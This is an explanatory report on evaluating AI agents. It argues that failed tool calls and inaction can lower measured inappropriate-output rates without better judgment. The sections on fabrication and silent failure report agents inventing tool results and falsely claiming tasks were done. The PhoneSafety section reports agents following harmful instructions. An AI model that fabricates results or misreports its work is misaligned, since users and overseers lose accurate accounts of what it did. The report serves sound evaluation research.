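# Why fewer inappropriate outputs do not imply better task success: failed tool calls in the evaluation of AI agents

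## What is measured when a model acts through tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, such as a search engine, a calendar or a company database. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, usually a tool's name with some arguments. A program around the model then carries out the request. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, describes a loop common to them. In each round, the agent collects an observation and proposes an action. The surrounding system then checks the proposal, runs the tool and updates the agent's memory.

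Evaluators want to know whether an agent finished the task, whether it did anything it should have left alone, such as sending an unwanted message, and whether its tool calls worked. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it may send few unwanted messages because it has good judgment, or because its calls keep failing and hardly any messages go out.

### From the model's text to the user's screen

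OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The developer has already given the model a tool's name (get_weather), a description, and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts. The model responds with a structured request that names get_weather and gives "Paris" as the location.

A model's tool call has no effect outside the model until the harness runs it. The harness is the software that parses the model's calls, runs the tools and returns the results. It must first find the call in the model's text and read it, and a missing bracket or the call's position can prevent this. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) tested models in a harness that ignores any call written inside the model's reasoning and acts only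 on calls that come after it.

The harness, or the server that hosts the tool, then compares the call with the declaration. A call is malformed if the harness cannot parse it or if it breaks the tool's declared format, and hallucinated if it names a tool, argument or object that does not exist. The number of calls that fail at this stage depends partly on the developer's settings. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which calls reliably follow the schema; without it, the model follows the schema on a best-effort basis. The same model can therefore look more competent under one configuration than under another.

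If the call passes, the application's code contacts the weather service. The model plays no part in this step, so the call can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the service being down. A person may also block the call. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which servers offer tools to models, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. A failed call is any attempted call that does not have its intended effect, whatever the cause.

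Suppose the service returns 25 degrees. The harness passes that to the model as text, and the model either makes another call or replies, "It is 25°C in Paris today." The reply is a delivered output, meaning it reached the user or changed the environment. An email sent through a tool would also be a delivered output, even if the model never mentioned it to the user.

After a tool call fails, the harness can return an error message, and the model can try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude models retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections before apologizing to the user. The log then contains three or four failed calls for the one apology the user sees.

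Retrying helps only if the model receives the reason for the failure, and some harnesses don't pass it on. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, by protocol contributor fredericbarthelet (2025), describes what happened when a user of the coding tool Cursor gave a flight date without a year. The model would send a date in 2024, which had already passed, and repeat the identical request three times because it never received the reason for the rejection. Under the protocol's revised guidance, applications should show the model such errors.

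### Producing an answer and choosing one

In a generative evaluation, the model must produce or do something, and the evaluator judges the result. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) formalizes this. The model receives a question and returns a response, and the evaluator decides whether the response belongs to the set of correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model also receives one correct answer and several wrong ones, and only has to tell them apart.

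Picking the correct answer from a list is easier than producing it, sometimes far easier. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing between two options gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten gives 10%. Agents at work aren't given a list of options that includes the right one, so evaluators have good reason to test agents by having them generate their own responses.

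Multiple-choice tests record bad choices that tests with tools can miss. If a question asks whether an assistant should forward a confidential file to a stranger and the model picks "yes", that choice is scored directly. A blank or garbled answer earns no credit either. If the model instead has a mailbox and tries to forward the file but gets the tool's name wrong, no file is sent, and an evaluator who inspects the outgoing mail finds nothing to object to.

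In generative evaluation, a failed call can hide a bad choice only when the evaluator looks for faults in the responses it receives. If the evaluator checks whether the response is correct, a missing response fails because it is not in the set of correct answers.

### Quality, success and execution

Quality measures count faults in what an agent delivers. One is the inappropriate-output rate, the frequency of delivered outputs that the agent should not have produced. Another is redundancy, meaning repetition that adds nothing. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that watch what a user does on a computer and offer help unasked. Its scoring scheme counts an unwanted offer as a false alarm, gives credit for silence when the user needs nothing, and marks silence as an error when the user needs help. Many quality measures do not count such missed needs.

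The task success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent met the goal, judged by the final result. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated software company, with chat messages, tickets and code, on questions with known answers. GPT-5 answered 60% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14%.

Checking the final result matters because an agent can give a final answer that is wrong, so the share of tasks it finishes is not evidence of an equal success rate. Of the agents Ouajdi and colleagues tested, the one that finished most often gave a final answer on 86% of 200 tasks, but matched only about 8% of the numbers in the reference answers. Their matching rule is strict because it compares numbers in order of appearance, so the 8% may understate the agent's accuracy somewhat.

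Execution measures describe the tool calls themselves, and the execution rate is the share of attempted calls that take effect. In the same experiments, the model Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning switched off attempted an average of 7.11 calls per task and 5.64 succeeded, giving an execution rate of about 79%. With reasoning on, it attempted fewer calls (6.37), but more succeeded (5.99). A count of attempts alone would have made the model look less active with reasoning on and would not have shown the increase in successful calls.

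Executing tool calls successfully does not guarantee task success either. Ouajdi and colleagues trained a larger model on complete reasoning traces. It executed almost all of its 6.68 calls per task but gave a final answer on only 17.5% of tasks. In MEMTRACK, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had average execution rates between roughly 90% and 96%, despite the fourfold difference in correct answers.

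### Redundant outputs and redundant calls

Output redundancy is how often an agent delivers outputs that repeat what is already known, present or done. If an agent posts the same summary to a team channel twice, the second post is redundant, and the team has to read it. Call redundancy is the share of attempted tool calls that add nothing, including repeats of a call that failed. Redundant calls use time and money, but the user may never notice them.

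Deshpande and colleagues measured call redundancy by having a language model judge whether each call repeated an earlier one or asked for something an earlier one had already covered, as when an agent lists all tickets and then fetches one of them. By this test, about 21% of GPT-5's calls were redundant, compared with 24% of Gemini's. In one run, a GPT-5 agent read all unread chat messages at its 11th call and again at its 23rd, but the person asking the question would have seen only the answer.

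In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) found far more waste with a broader definition. They examined 221 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need several tools, and found that 68.0% of calls could be deleted or merged without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. The gap between 21% and 68.0% reflects different models and tasks as well as different definitions, so it would be a mistake to rank the models by it.

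Call redundancy and output redundancy can also move in opposite directions. In the Cursor example, the model sent the same useless request three times and booked no flight. Two of the three calls were repeats, but output redundancy was zero because there was no output to repeat. Readers can't easily interpret a reported drop in redundancy without knowing which kind fell.

### Rates per task and per output

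Every frequency needs a denominator, and for inappropriate outputs there are two common ones. A rate per task divides the number of inappropriate outputs by the number of tasks, including tasks in which the agent delivered nothing. A rate per output divides by the number of outputs delivered. (Some evaluators instead report the share of tasks with at least one fault, which is different again: 82.8% of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined contained a removable call.)

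The choice can reverse a ranking. One can calculate the underlying counts from the percentages Lu and colleagues published, treating each recorded event as a task. For the two models below, this gives 227 events, slightly fewer than the 233 in the test set. A trained model judged the offers in place of the user.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Offers of help made | 67 | 216 |
| Unwanted offers | 42 | 112 |
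| Unwanted offers per event | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Unwanted offers per offer made | 62.7% | 51.9% |
| Events where the user needed help and got no offer | 66 | 2 |

Claude 3 Sonnet made far fewer unwanted offers per event than the other model, but a larger share of its offers were unwanted, nearly two thirds. Lu and colleagues report the rate per offer, which is fairer here because it does not reward a model for offering less. That rate still leaves out the 66 times Claude 3 Sonnet stayed silent when the user needed help, which only a success measure would count. These are old models, and failed tool calls did not cause their silence. But a count of unwanted offers would be the same if a model had tried to make an offer and the call had failed.

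A quality measure counts faults in what an agent delivered, so an agent that delivers little has few faults to count. If the evaluator reads the low count as a sign of restraint or competence, an agent that could not work its tools gets credit for judgment it may not have. Measures of effort have the same weakness. The efficiency score in MEMTRACK gives full marks to any run with fewer than ten tool calls, including a run with none. Deshpande and colleagues recognize this and warn that higher efficiency or lower redundancy is generally undesirable if it comes with a real drop in correctness. Training can also push a model toward inaction. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional reward for using fewer calls, it drifted toward making none.

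## How a failed tool call makes a model look cleaner

When a failed tool call prevents an unwanted output, the evaluator counts one fewer fault. A short calculation shows how large this effect is and when it reverses the ranking of two models.

### The rate as a product of three factors

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on a set of tasks and reports the number of inappropriate outputs per task. That rate is the product of three quantities:

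- *a*, the number of calls attempted per task, counting only calls meant to produce an output, such as sending a message
- *e*, the execution rate of those calls
- *q*, the share of delivered outputs that are inappropriate

Inappropriate outputs per task = *a* × *e* × *q*

The equation's three factors are attempted calls over tasks, delivered outputs over attempted calls, and inappropriate outputs over delivered outputs. When these are multiplied, the attempted calls and delivered outputs cancel, which leaves inappropriate outputs over tasks. The equation therefore holds for any agent, as long as each successful call delivers one output and the evaluator counts every attempt, including retries.

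The model's judgment about when to act affects *a* and *q*, while the execution rate *e* depends on whether its calls work. If *e* falls from 100% to 60% and *a* and *q* stay the same, the inappropriate-output rate falls by 40% with no change in judgment.

Agents seem to keep trying when their tools stop working. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed software between agents and their tools to return errors, alter results or delay them. The average task-completion score, assigned by a language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The number of tool calls per run did not change significantly in any of the three agent frameworks they tested, so counting attempts would not have revealed the problem.

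### Two assistants that send reminders

Suppose an assistant that posts reminders faces 100 situations. In 60 of them, the user needs a reminder. In the other 40, the user has already acted, so a reminder would be redundant.

Model A tries to send 50 needed reminders and 10 redundant ones, and all of them arrive. Model B tries to send 50 needed reminders and 20 redundant ones, so its judgment is worse. But 60% of Model B's calls of each kind fail, so only 20 needed and 8 redundant reminders arrive.

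| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed reminders attempted | 50 | 50 |
| Redundant reminders attempted | 10 | 20 |
| Calls attempted per situation (*a*) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Execution rate (*e*) | 100% | 40% |
| Redundant share of delivered reminders (*q*) | 17% | 29% |
| Redundant reminders per situation (*a* × *e* × *q*) | 10% | 8% |
| Needed reminders that arrived, out of 60 | 83% | 33% |

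Model B has fewer redundant reminders per situation and would win a comparison on that measure alone. Of the reminders it does deliver, a larger share is redundant, and it reaches far fewer of the users who need one. (These are meant as long-run rates. In a real test with only 100 situations, a gap of 8 against 10 could easily be chance.)

Model B attempts 20 redundant reminders per 100 situations, so it delivers 20 × *e* of them. That is fewer than Model A's 10 whenever *e* is below 50%. In general, the threshold is the number of redundant reminders Model A delivers divided by the number Model B attempts. When the two models are closer in judgment, fewer failures are enough to rank them in the wrong order. For example, if Model B had attempted 11 redundant reminders instead of 20, the threshold would be 10/11, or about 91%.

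An execution rate below 50% is possible even though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged roughly 90% or more in MEMTRACK, because an output often depends on several calls in a row. If sending a reminder takes seven calls, each works 90% of the time and the agent can't recover from a failure, the reminder arrives about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Many of these failures would happen before the model writes the call that sends the reminder. In the log, they would lower *a* rather than *e*, and the model would appear not to have tried.

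Even a success measure can count some failed calls as correct. Suppose the evaluator scores all 100 situations and counts silence as correct when the user has already acted. Model A gets 50 + 30 = 80% and Model B gets 20 + 32 = 52%. Twelve of Model B's 32 correct silences occurred only because redundant reminders failed to send. With working tools, Model B would have scored 70%, so the failures removed 30 correct results and added 12.

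### When failures fall mostly on redundant calls

In the example, ranking the models by the share of delivered reminders that were redundant still gives the correct order. Failed tool calls removed needed and redundant reminders in the same proportion, so the share was 29%, as it would have been with working tools.

This protection disappears if redundant calls fail more often than needed ones. Suppose the calendar deletes an entry once the user has dealt with it. A redundant reminder then refers to an identifier that no longer exists, so the tool rejects the call. If 20 of Model B's 50 needed reminders arrive, as before, but only 2 of its 20 redundant ones do, redundant reminders make up 2 of 22 delivered, or 9%, against 17% for Model A. Model B now looks cleaner both per situation and per output, but it still delivers only 33% of the needed reminders.

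Model A delivers 10 redundant reminders for every 50 needed ones, a ratio of 0.2. Model B attempts redundant and needed reminders in a ratio of 0.4. Its delivered ratio drops below 0.2, producing the reversal, when its redundant calls are less than half as likely to succeed as its needed calls. Here they are a quarter as likely (10% against 40%).

Someone choosing a complete product may reasonably count the calendar's check in its favor, because users do receive fewer redundant reminders. But the calendar, not Model B, prevents those reminders, and they will come back if the developer connects Model B to a tool that accepts old identifiers.

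Uneven failures can also make a model look worse than it is. Calls for needed reminders might fail more often because their arguments are harder to get right, such as a date the model has to calculate. If only 20 of the 50 needed reminders arrived, but all 20 redundant ones did, half of Model B's output would be redundant.

### What agents do after a failure

The calculation so far assumes that an agent produces no text after a failed call. Agents can also retry, try another tool, or answer without the information they were looking for. Iannillo and colleagues classified what happened after 1,302 calls affected by a fault. In 57% of cases the agent called a different tool, in 22% it stopped and gave its answer, and in 21% it called the same tool again. No run ended at that point without any text.

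The framework around the model influenced this choice. In a framework that makes a new plan every round, 68% of the affected calls led to a different tool. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, with the same two models, 49% led straight to a final answer.

An agent that writes to the user still counts as silent here if it produces none of the outputs being evaluated. For example, if it replies "I couldn't send the reminder" and the evaluator inspects only reminders, there is nothing to judge. Of the possible reactions to a failed call, only silence reliably makes the model look better. Retries raise call redundancy and may still deliver the unwanted output, and fabricated answers add bad outputs that a working tool might have prevented.

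### Repeated calls

Suppose Model B tries each reminder up to three times, and each attempt has an independent 40% chance of working. Each reminder then arrives with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so about 39 needed and 16 redundant reminders get through. Model B's rate of redundant reminders is now 16% per situation, worse than Model A's 10%, even though the execution rate per call is still 40%. Model B also makes about 137 calls instead of 70.

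Retrying doesn't help if the cause of the failure persists. If Model B makes each of its 42 failing calls three times without changing them, it makes 154 calls in total and still delivers 28 reminders. Permanent faults may be common. Iannillo and colleagues examined problem reports from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, and 91% of the faults they used to build their test were permanent. The true share is probably lower, because developers are more likely to report a permanent fault than a temporary one.

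Whether a model should retry therefore depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, where repeating the call may work, from errors that require a corrected call and errors the agent cannot fix. In its tests, models often failed to retry when they should have. After a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

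Much smaller models have the opposite problem. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after the harness recorded it. Having the text of the call in context, where the model tends to copy it, accounted for 83% of the increase. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the text of the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, so a developer can reduce this form of call redundancy without changing the model.

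Larger models also repeat tool calls, but some do so far more than others. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tasks in which an agent called the same tool with identical arguments more than once. The tasks were sets of questions that the agent had to answer by searching Wikipedia.

| Model and way of planning | Tasks with a repeated call |
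|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, one step at a time | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, one step at a time | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one step at a time | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole plan in advance | 5.9% |

Otani and colleagues limited the search tool to its top result, which made searches fail more often. With this limit, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 66.9% of tasks when it planned one step at a time and in 13.9% when it planned in advance. These figures include repeats of calls that had worked, so the share of tasks with repeats after a failure may be lower.

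Retries can also end without an answer. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, analyzes 6,617 tool errors and reports that weaker models often got stuck in loops of similar calls, while stronger ones escaped. In the GAIA runs that Ye and colleagues examined, such loops often continued until the agent reached its call limit and could no longer answer. One agent used all 20 of its calls, only 5 of which advanced the task, and gave no answer. A run like this has very high call redundancy and no inappropriate outputs. Of the runs with repeated calls, 68.1% ended with a wrong result.

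Retrying after a timeout carries a further risk, because the original call may have worked. If the server sent the reminder but failed to confirm it, the log shows a failure, the agent tries again, and the user gets two reminders. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents that retried after an ambiguous error without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking first whether the action had taken place reduced duplicates.

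Some services prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize a repeated request, but the model has to use the key correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an additional key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. How much duplicate output a model produces after a timeout can therefore depend on a few words in the prompt.

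### Fabricated answers

An agent whose tool has failed may make up the missing result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced faults at chosen points. Of 2,100 such runs, 45.6% ended with a correct answer and 17.3% with a fabrication, meaning the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In the remaining 37.1%, the agent reported that the information was unavailable or gave no result.

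The last column below shows the number of fabrications divided by the number of runs in which the agent gave a result, right or wrong. Readers can calculate it from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | No result | Fabricated, as a share of results given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
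| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated results in almost the same share of runs. But Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly nearly twice as often, and the results it gave were much less likely to be fabricated. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar fabrication rate per run because it gave no result in almost half its runs. In some of those runs it honestly reported failure, which is the right response when the data cannot be reached, so the share of runs without a result does not measure incompetence alone. A low fabrication rate can also accompany real success, as it did for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least and succeeded most.

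The type of fault affected fabrication more than the model did. Fabrication was most common (38.3%) when a tool returned part of the data without any sign that the rest was missing. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. When the operating system denied permission, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% they gave no result or said they couldn't get one.

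Kaynar and colleagues also found less fabrication in runs with more retries. With lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, and those that retried three or more times did so in 7.0%. They conclude that agents fabricate mainly because they accept bad data without noticing, and seldom because repeated failures reduce their options. But the agents that retried three or more times also gave few results. They were correct in only 10.9% of runs, and about 39% of the results they gave were fabrications, compared with 31% for agents that retried at most once. The 39% is based on only about 23 results, so it does not show that retrying makes an answer either more or less reliable.

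In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made recovery impossible by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for a specific value, such as an account balance, that the only available tool never returned. The model gave a dishonest response in 14.1% of 688 cases, almost always by stating a value that the tool's output didn't support. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error and 45.3% when it returned a success message with the value blacked out. Instructing the model to begin each answer by stating whether the retrieval had worked reduced the overall rate to 0.87%.

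The zero rate of fabrication after reported errors does not hold for every agent. The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment sometimes fabricated after a plain refusal, perhaps because they included weaker models and worked on longer tasks with other sources to turn to. In both experiments, hidden failures were more dangerous than reported ones. Evaluators are also most likely to miss hidden failures, because the log records the call as successful.

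Sethi and colleagues included runs without any answer in their denominator, and they point out that such runs cannot contain a fabrication. This makes their estimate cautious, but it also means that a model that often gave no answer would look more honest on this test.

A fabrication raises the inappropriate-output rate only if the evaluator checks the place where it occurs. An agent may tell the user that it sent a reminder when the call failed, and an evaluator who counts redundant reminders will find none. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that agents designed to signal explicitly when they finish falsely reported completion in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps.

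Answers without support from a tool aren't always wrong. One agent that Iannillo and colleagues tested did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but 1.2 for its use of tools. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the evaluator cares about the answer or how the agent reached it.

### Confounder, mediator or missing data

Failed execution might loosely be called a confounder, and *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026), on the software that runs models on local machines, has the phrase "hidden confounds" in its subtitle. In the strict sense, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the effect, and so creates a misleading association between them. Here the supposed cause is the choice of model, and the effect is the number of inappropriate outputs. If an evaluator's setup assigns Model A to a harness that reads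 its calls correctly and Model B to one that garbles them, the setup is a confounder because it determines which harness each model runs in and also changes the number of inappropriate outputs. Running both models in the same suitable harness solves the problem.

The word fits badly when Model B writes malformed calls itself. Execution is then a mediator, a step through which the cause produces its effect. Compared with Model A, Model B's worse judgment doubles the number of redundant reminders attempted, from 10 to 20, but its worse execution means that only 40% of them arrive. The rate therefore falls from 10% to 8%. An evaluator who wants to know what users will experience should report the 8%. An evaluator who wants to compare judgment should estimate the rates if execution were equal. With working tools, they would be 20% for Model B and 10% for Model A.

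Failures cannot always be attributed to either the model or the harness alone. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes failures that occur only when a particular model's behavior is combined with a particular harness's way of reading calls or managing context. Keeping the model fixed shows how much the harness contributes. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared harnesses on medical tasks. In 9 of 10 combinations of model and test environment, the harnesses differed more in how often a run ended with an answer than in the scores of the answers. Switching off one harness's tool-search feature raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on 12 web tasks.

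An evaluator also can't make the models comparable simply by discarding the runs in which calls failed. This produces a conditional rate, one computed only on selected runs, and those runs may not be comparable across models. If Model B's calls work mostly on easy tasks, the evaluator is comparing Model B on easy tasks with Model A on all of them. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable instructions for agents, cites a similar problem in work by Cho and Park. Agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a stored skill than on tasks where they didn't. But when the same tasks were compared with and without retrieval, agents did worse with it.

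Failed calls can also be treated as missing data. Each reminder that Model B attempts is either needed or redundant, and a failure prevents the evaluator from seeing which. How much this matters depends on why the calls fail:

- If failures are unrelated to whether a reminder is needed, the delivered reminders are a fair sample. Model B's redundant share is 29% with or without them.
- If failures depend on something the evaluator has recorded, such as the length of the arguments, the evaluator can compare like with like and correct for it.
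- If a reminder fails because it is redundant, as with the deleted calendar entries, the delivered reminders are a biased sample. They give 9% where the true share among attempts is 29%, and collecting more of them does not help.

In *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, the evaluators rerun a task after an unreadable output, an empty answer or certain tool failures, but keep wrong answers. Rerunning shows more clearly what an agent can do when its tool calls work, but it hides how often they fail unless the evaluators report the number of reruns.

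*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of a model's tool calls that are hallucinated, counting pointless repeats as hallucinations. The paper sets this share to zero for a task with no calls. That is reasonable for tasks the available tools can't solve, which make up well over half of the test, but it also gives a model that does nothing on a solvable task the best possible score.

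Whether a failed call counts as missing data depends on the question. If the question is how many redundant reminders reached the user, zero is the correct count, because the reminder did not arrive. But someone assessing the model's judgment needs to know what the model decided, even though the call produced no result. The evaluator can often recover that decision from the failed call, since a call with a missing bracket may still show the reminder's intended recipient and subject. If an earlier failure stopped the agent before it wrote the reminder, the log contains no decision, and the evaluator has to run the task again with working tools.

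## Evidence that models which do less look cleaner

In the reminder example, Model B looked better only because its calls failed. To show this in a real evaluation, a researcher would have to count the failed calls, then show that some would have produced unwanted outputs and that the model's score improved as a result. There is little direct evidence of this kind, but there is better evidence for the broader claim that an agent that does less, for whatever reason, can look cleaner than one that does more. There are exceptions, including a model whose tool calls mostly failed and which still gave a wrong answer to almost every question.

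### Phone agents at risky moments

Some agents operate a smartphone by looking at the screen and choosing the next tap, swipe or text entry. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these agents on PhoneSafety, a benchmark of 700 moments at which the next action could be safe or unsafe. The moments come from tasks that human annotators carried out in more than 130 Chinese apps on real Android phones. In one, a user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen shows that the download requires a paid subscription.

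The agent receives the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and proposes one action. There are three possible outcomes:

- The agent takes a safe action, such as asking the user before paying.
- The agent takes an unsafe action, such as tapping the subscription button.
- The agent does nothing useful. It may tap somewhere irrelevant, leave the page or produce a malformed action.

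In the song example, the user pays nothing in the first and third cases, so an evaluator who checks only for unauthorized payments can't tell them apart.

The table shows the results for the 684 cases that Tang and colleagues could score automatically. The first column of figures comes from a separate test of ordinary phone use.

| Agent | Success in ordinary phone use | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful |
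|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

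AutoGLM 9B has a slightly lower unsafe rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it is by far the weakest agent at ordinary phone use. It took 65 unsafe actions to Gemini's 71, a difference that could be chance. Even equal unsafe rates would be misleading, because Gemini took the safe action more than three times as often and AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases.

Splitting the cases by type makes the two agents look less alike. In 192 cases, the user's instruction is harmful and the agent should refuse it. In the other 492, the agent has to, for example, ask for confirmation, avoid a deceptive button or decline a permission. One can calculate the counts from the published percentages.

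| | AutoGLM 9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: unsafe | 64 (33%) | 15 (8%) |
| Harmful instructions: nothing useful | 97 (51%) | 27 (14%) |
| Other cases: unsafe | 1 (0.2%) | 56 (11%) |
| Other cases: nothing useful | 392 (80%) | 162 (33%) |

AutoGLM followed harmful instructions about four times as often as Gemini. In many of these cases, any readable action that continues the task counts as unsafe, so an agent can act unsafely without tapping a particular button. In the other cases, where the unsafe action is often a tap in a specific place, such as a payment button, AutoGLM acted unsafely only once in 492 attempts.

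AutoGLM's failures may also have been uneven, like the reminders that failed because they were redundant. In the 216 cases that call for the user's confirmation, it took the safe action 80 times and never took the unsafe one. An agent can ask the user a question without locating anything on the screen, but it usually has to tap accurately to pay or send something. Poor aim would then prevent unsafe actions but not safe ones. If so, AutoGLM's judgment would look better than it is even when unsafe actions are measured as a share of its safe and unsafe actions combined.

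Results on a harder subset are consistent with this. Tang and colleagues selected 102 cases in which both the safe and the unsafe action were taps on clearly separate targets. AutoGLM never hit either target, so its unsafe rate was 0%, the lowest of the eight agents, and its safe rate was also 0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action in 7.8% of cases and the safe action in 54.9%.

However, an agent that often fails to act doesn't always have a low unsafe rate. MobileAgent 3.5, MAI-UI 8B and GELab-Zero 4B did nothing useful in about half of all cases but still had the three highest unsafe rates, because they often chose unsafe actions when they did act. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest unsafe rate and took the safe action in most cases.

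PhoneSafety comes fairly close to the claim about failed tool calls, but it doesn't isolate them. The agents proposed actions that no phone carried out, and Tang and colleagues counted malformed actions together with misplaced taps and irrelevant actions. Some of AutoGLM's 97 useless responses to harmful instructions were probably malformed, because when the right response is to stop, only an unreadable output counts as useless.

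Useless actions also don't always reflect inability. Of the 2,390 such actions across the eight agents, 98 were requests to the user when the expected action was something else, such as tapping a safe button. Counting all 98 as safe would raise AutoGLM's safe rate from 19.0% to 23.5% but would not change the ranking by safe rate. The prompt can also change how often the same model takes useless actions. In a separate test on 200 cases, Tang and colleagues told agents that they could proceed without asking when the user's instruction already gave them enough authority, and Gemini's share of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5%.

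### The same models without screenshots

AutoGLM and Gemini differ in judgment as well as ability, so comparing them can't show how much inability alone lowers the unsafe rate. Measuring that requires making the same model less able to act, which Tang and colleagues did by removing the screenshots from 200 cases. The agents still received the user's instruction and the recent history. The table gives averages for the five models tested: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Seed 2.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi 2.5 and GPT-5.5.

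| | With screenshots | Without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| Unsafe | 13.0% | 4.1% |
| Nothing useful | 35.3% | 77.0% |

Hiding the screen lowered the unsafe rate for every model, but that rate alone does not show that it makes a phone agent three times as safe.

Without screenshots, the unsafe rate fell mostly because the models acted less often. They took a relevant action in 64.7% of cases with screenshots and 23.0% without. About 20% of those actions were unsafe with screenshots, and about 18% without. If the unsafe share had stayed at 20%, the unsafe rate would still have fallen to 4.6%, so the drop in relevant actions accounts for about 8.4 of the 8.9 percentage points by which the unsafe rate fell.

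Kimi 2.5 looked safer because its unsafe rate fell from 25.5% to 10.0%, but its choices got worse. The unsafe share of its relevant actions rose from 44% to 59%.

This is the strongest experimental evidence that doing less can make a model look safer, since the models and the cases stayed the same. But the experiment didn't test failed calls. Removing the screenshot takes away information, and a model that can't see the screen may have good reason to do less. Its situation is more like using a broken tool that returns no data than making a call with a missing bracket.

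The effect was smaller when Tang and colleagues removed the history but kept the screenshot. The average share of useless actions rose to 40.6%, and the unsafe rate fell to 10.4%. GPT-5.5, however, took slightly fewer useless actions than it had with the history.

### An email agent that makes no calls

Rewording a request can also make an agent do less. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles, and a second model checked that each version still asked for the same thing. The formal versions used complete sentences, avoided slang and contractions, and often moved the main verb into a subordinate clause. For example, "Delete the email" might become "I would be grateful if you could delete the email".

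One of their tests used 90 email tasks from WorkBench, a simulated workplace. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted each task three times with 26 tools available. The evaluators compared the final state of the workplace with the correct one. The published percentages correspond to the following counts out of 270 runs.

| | Original wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final state | 245 (90.7%) | 212 (78.5%) |
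| No tool call | 1 (0.4%) | 33 (12.2%) |
| Unwanted side effect | 24 (8.9%) | 13 (4.8%) |

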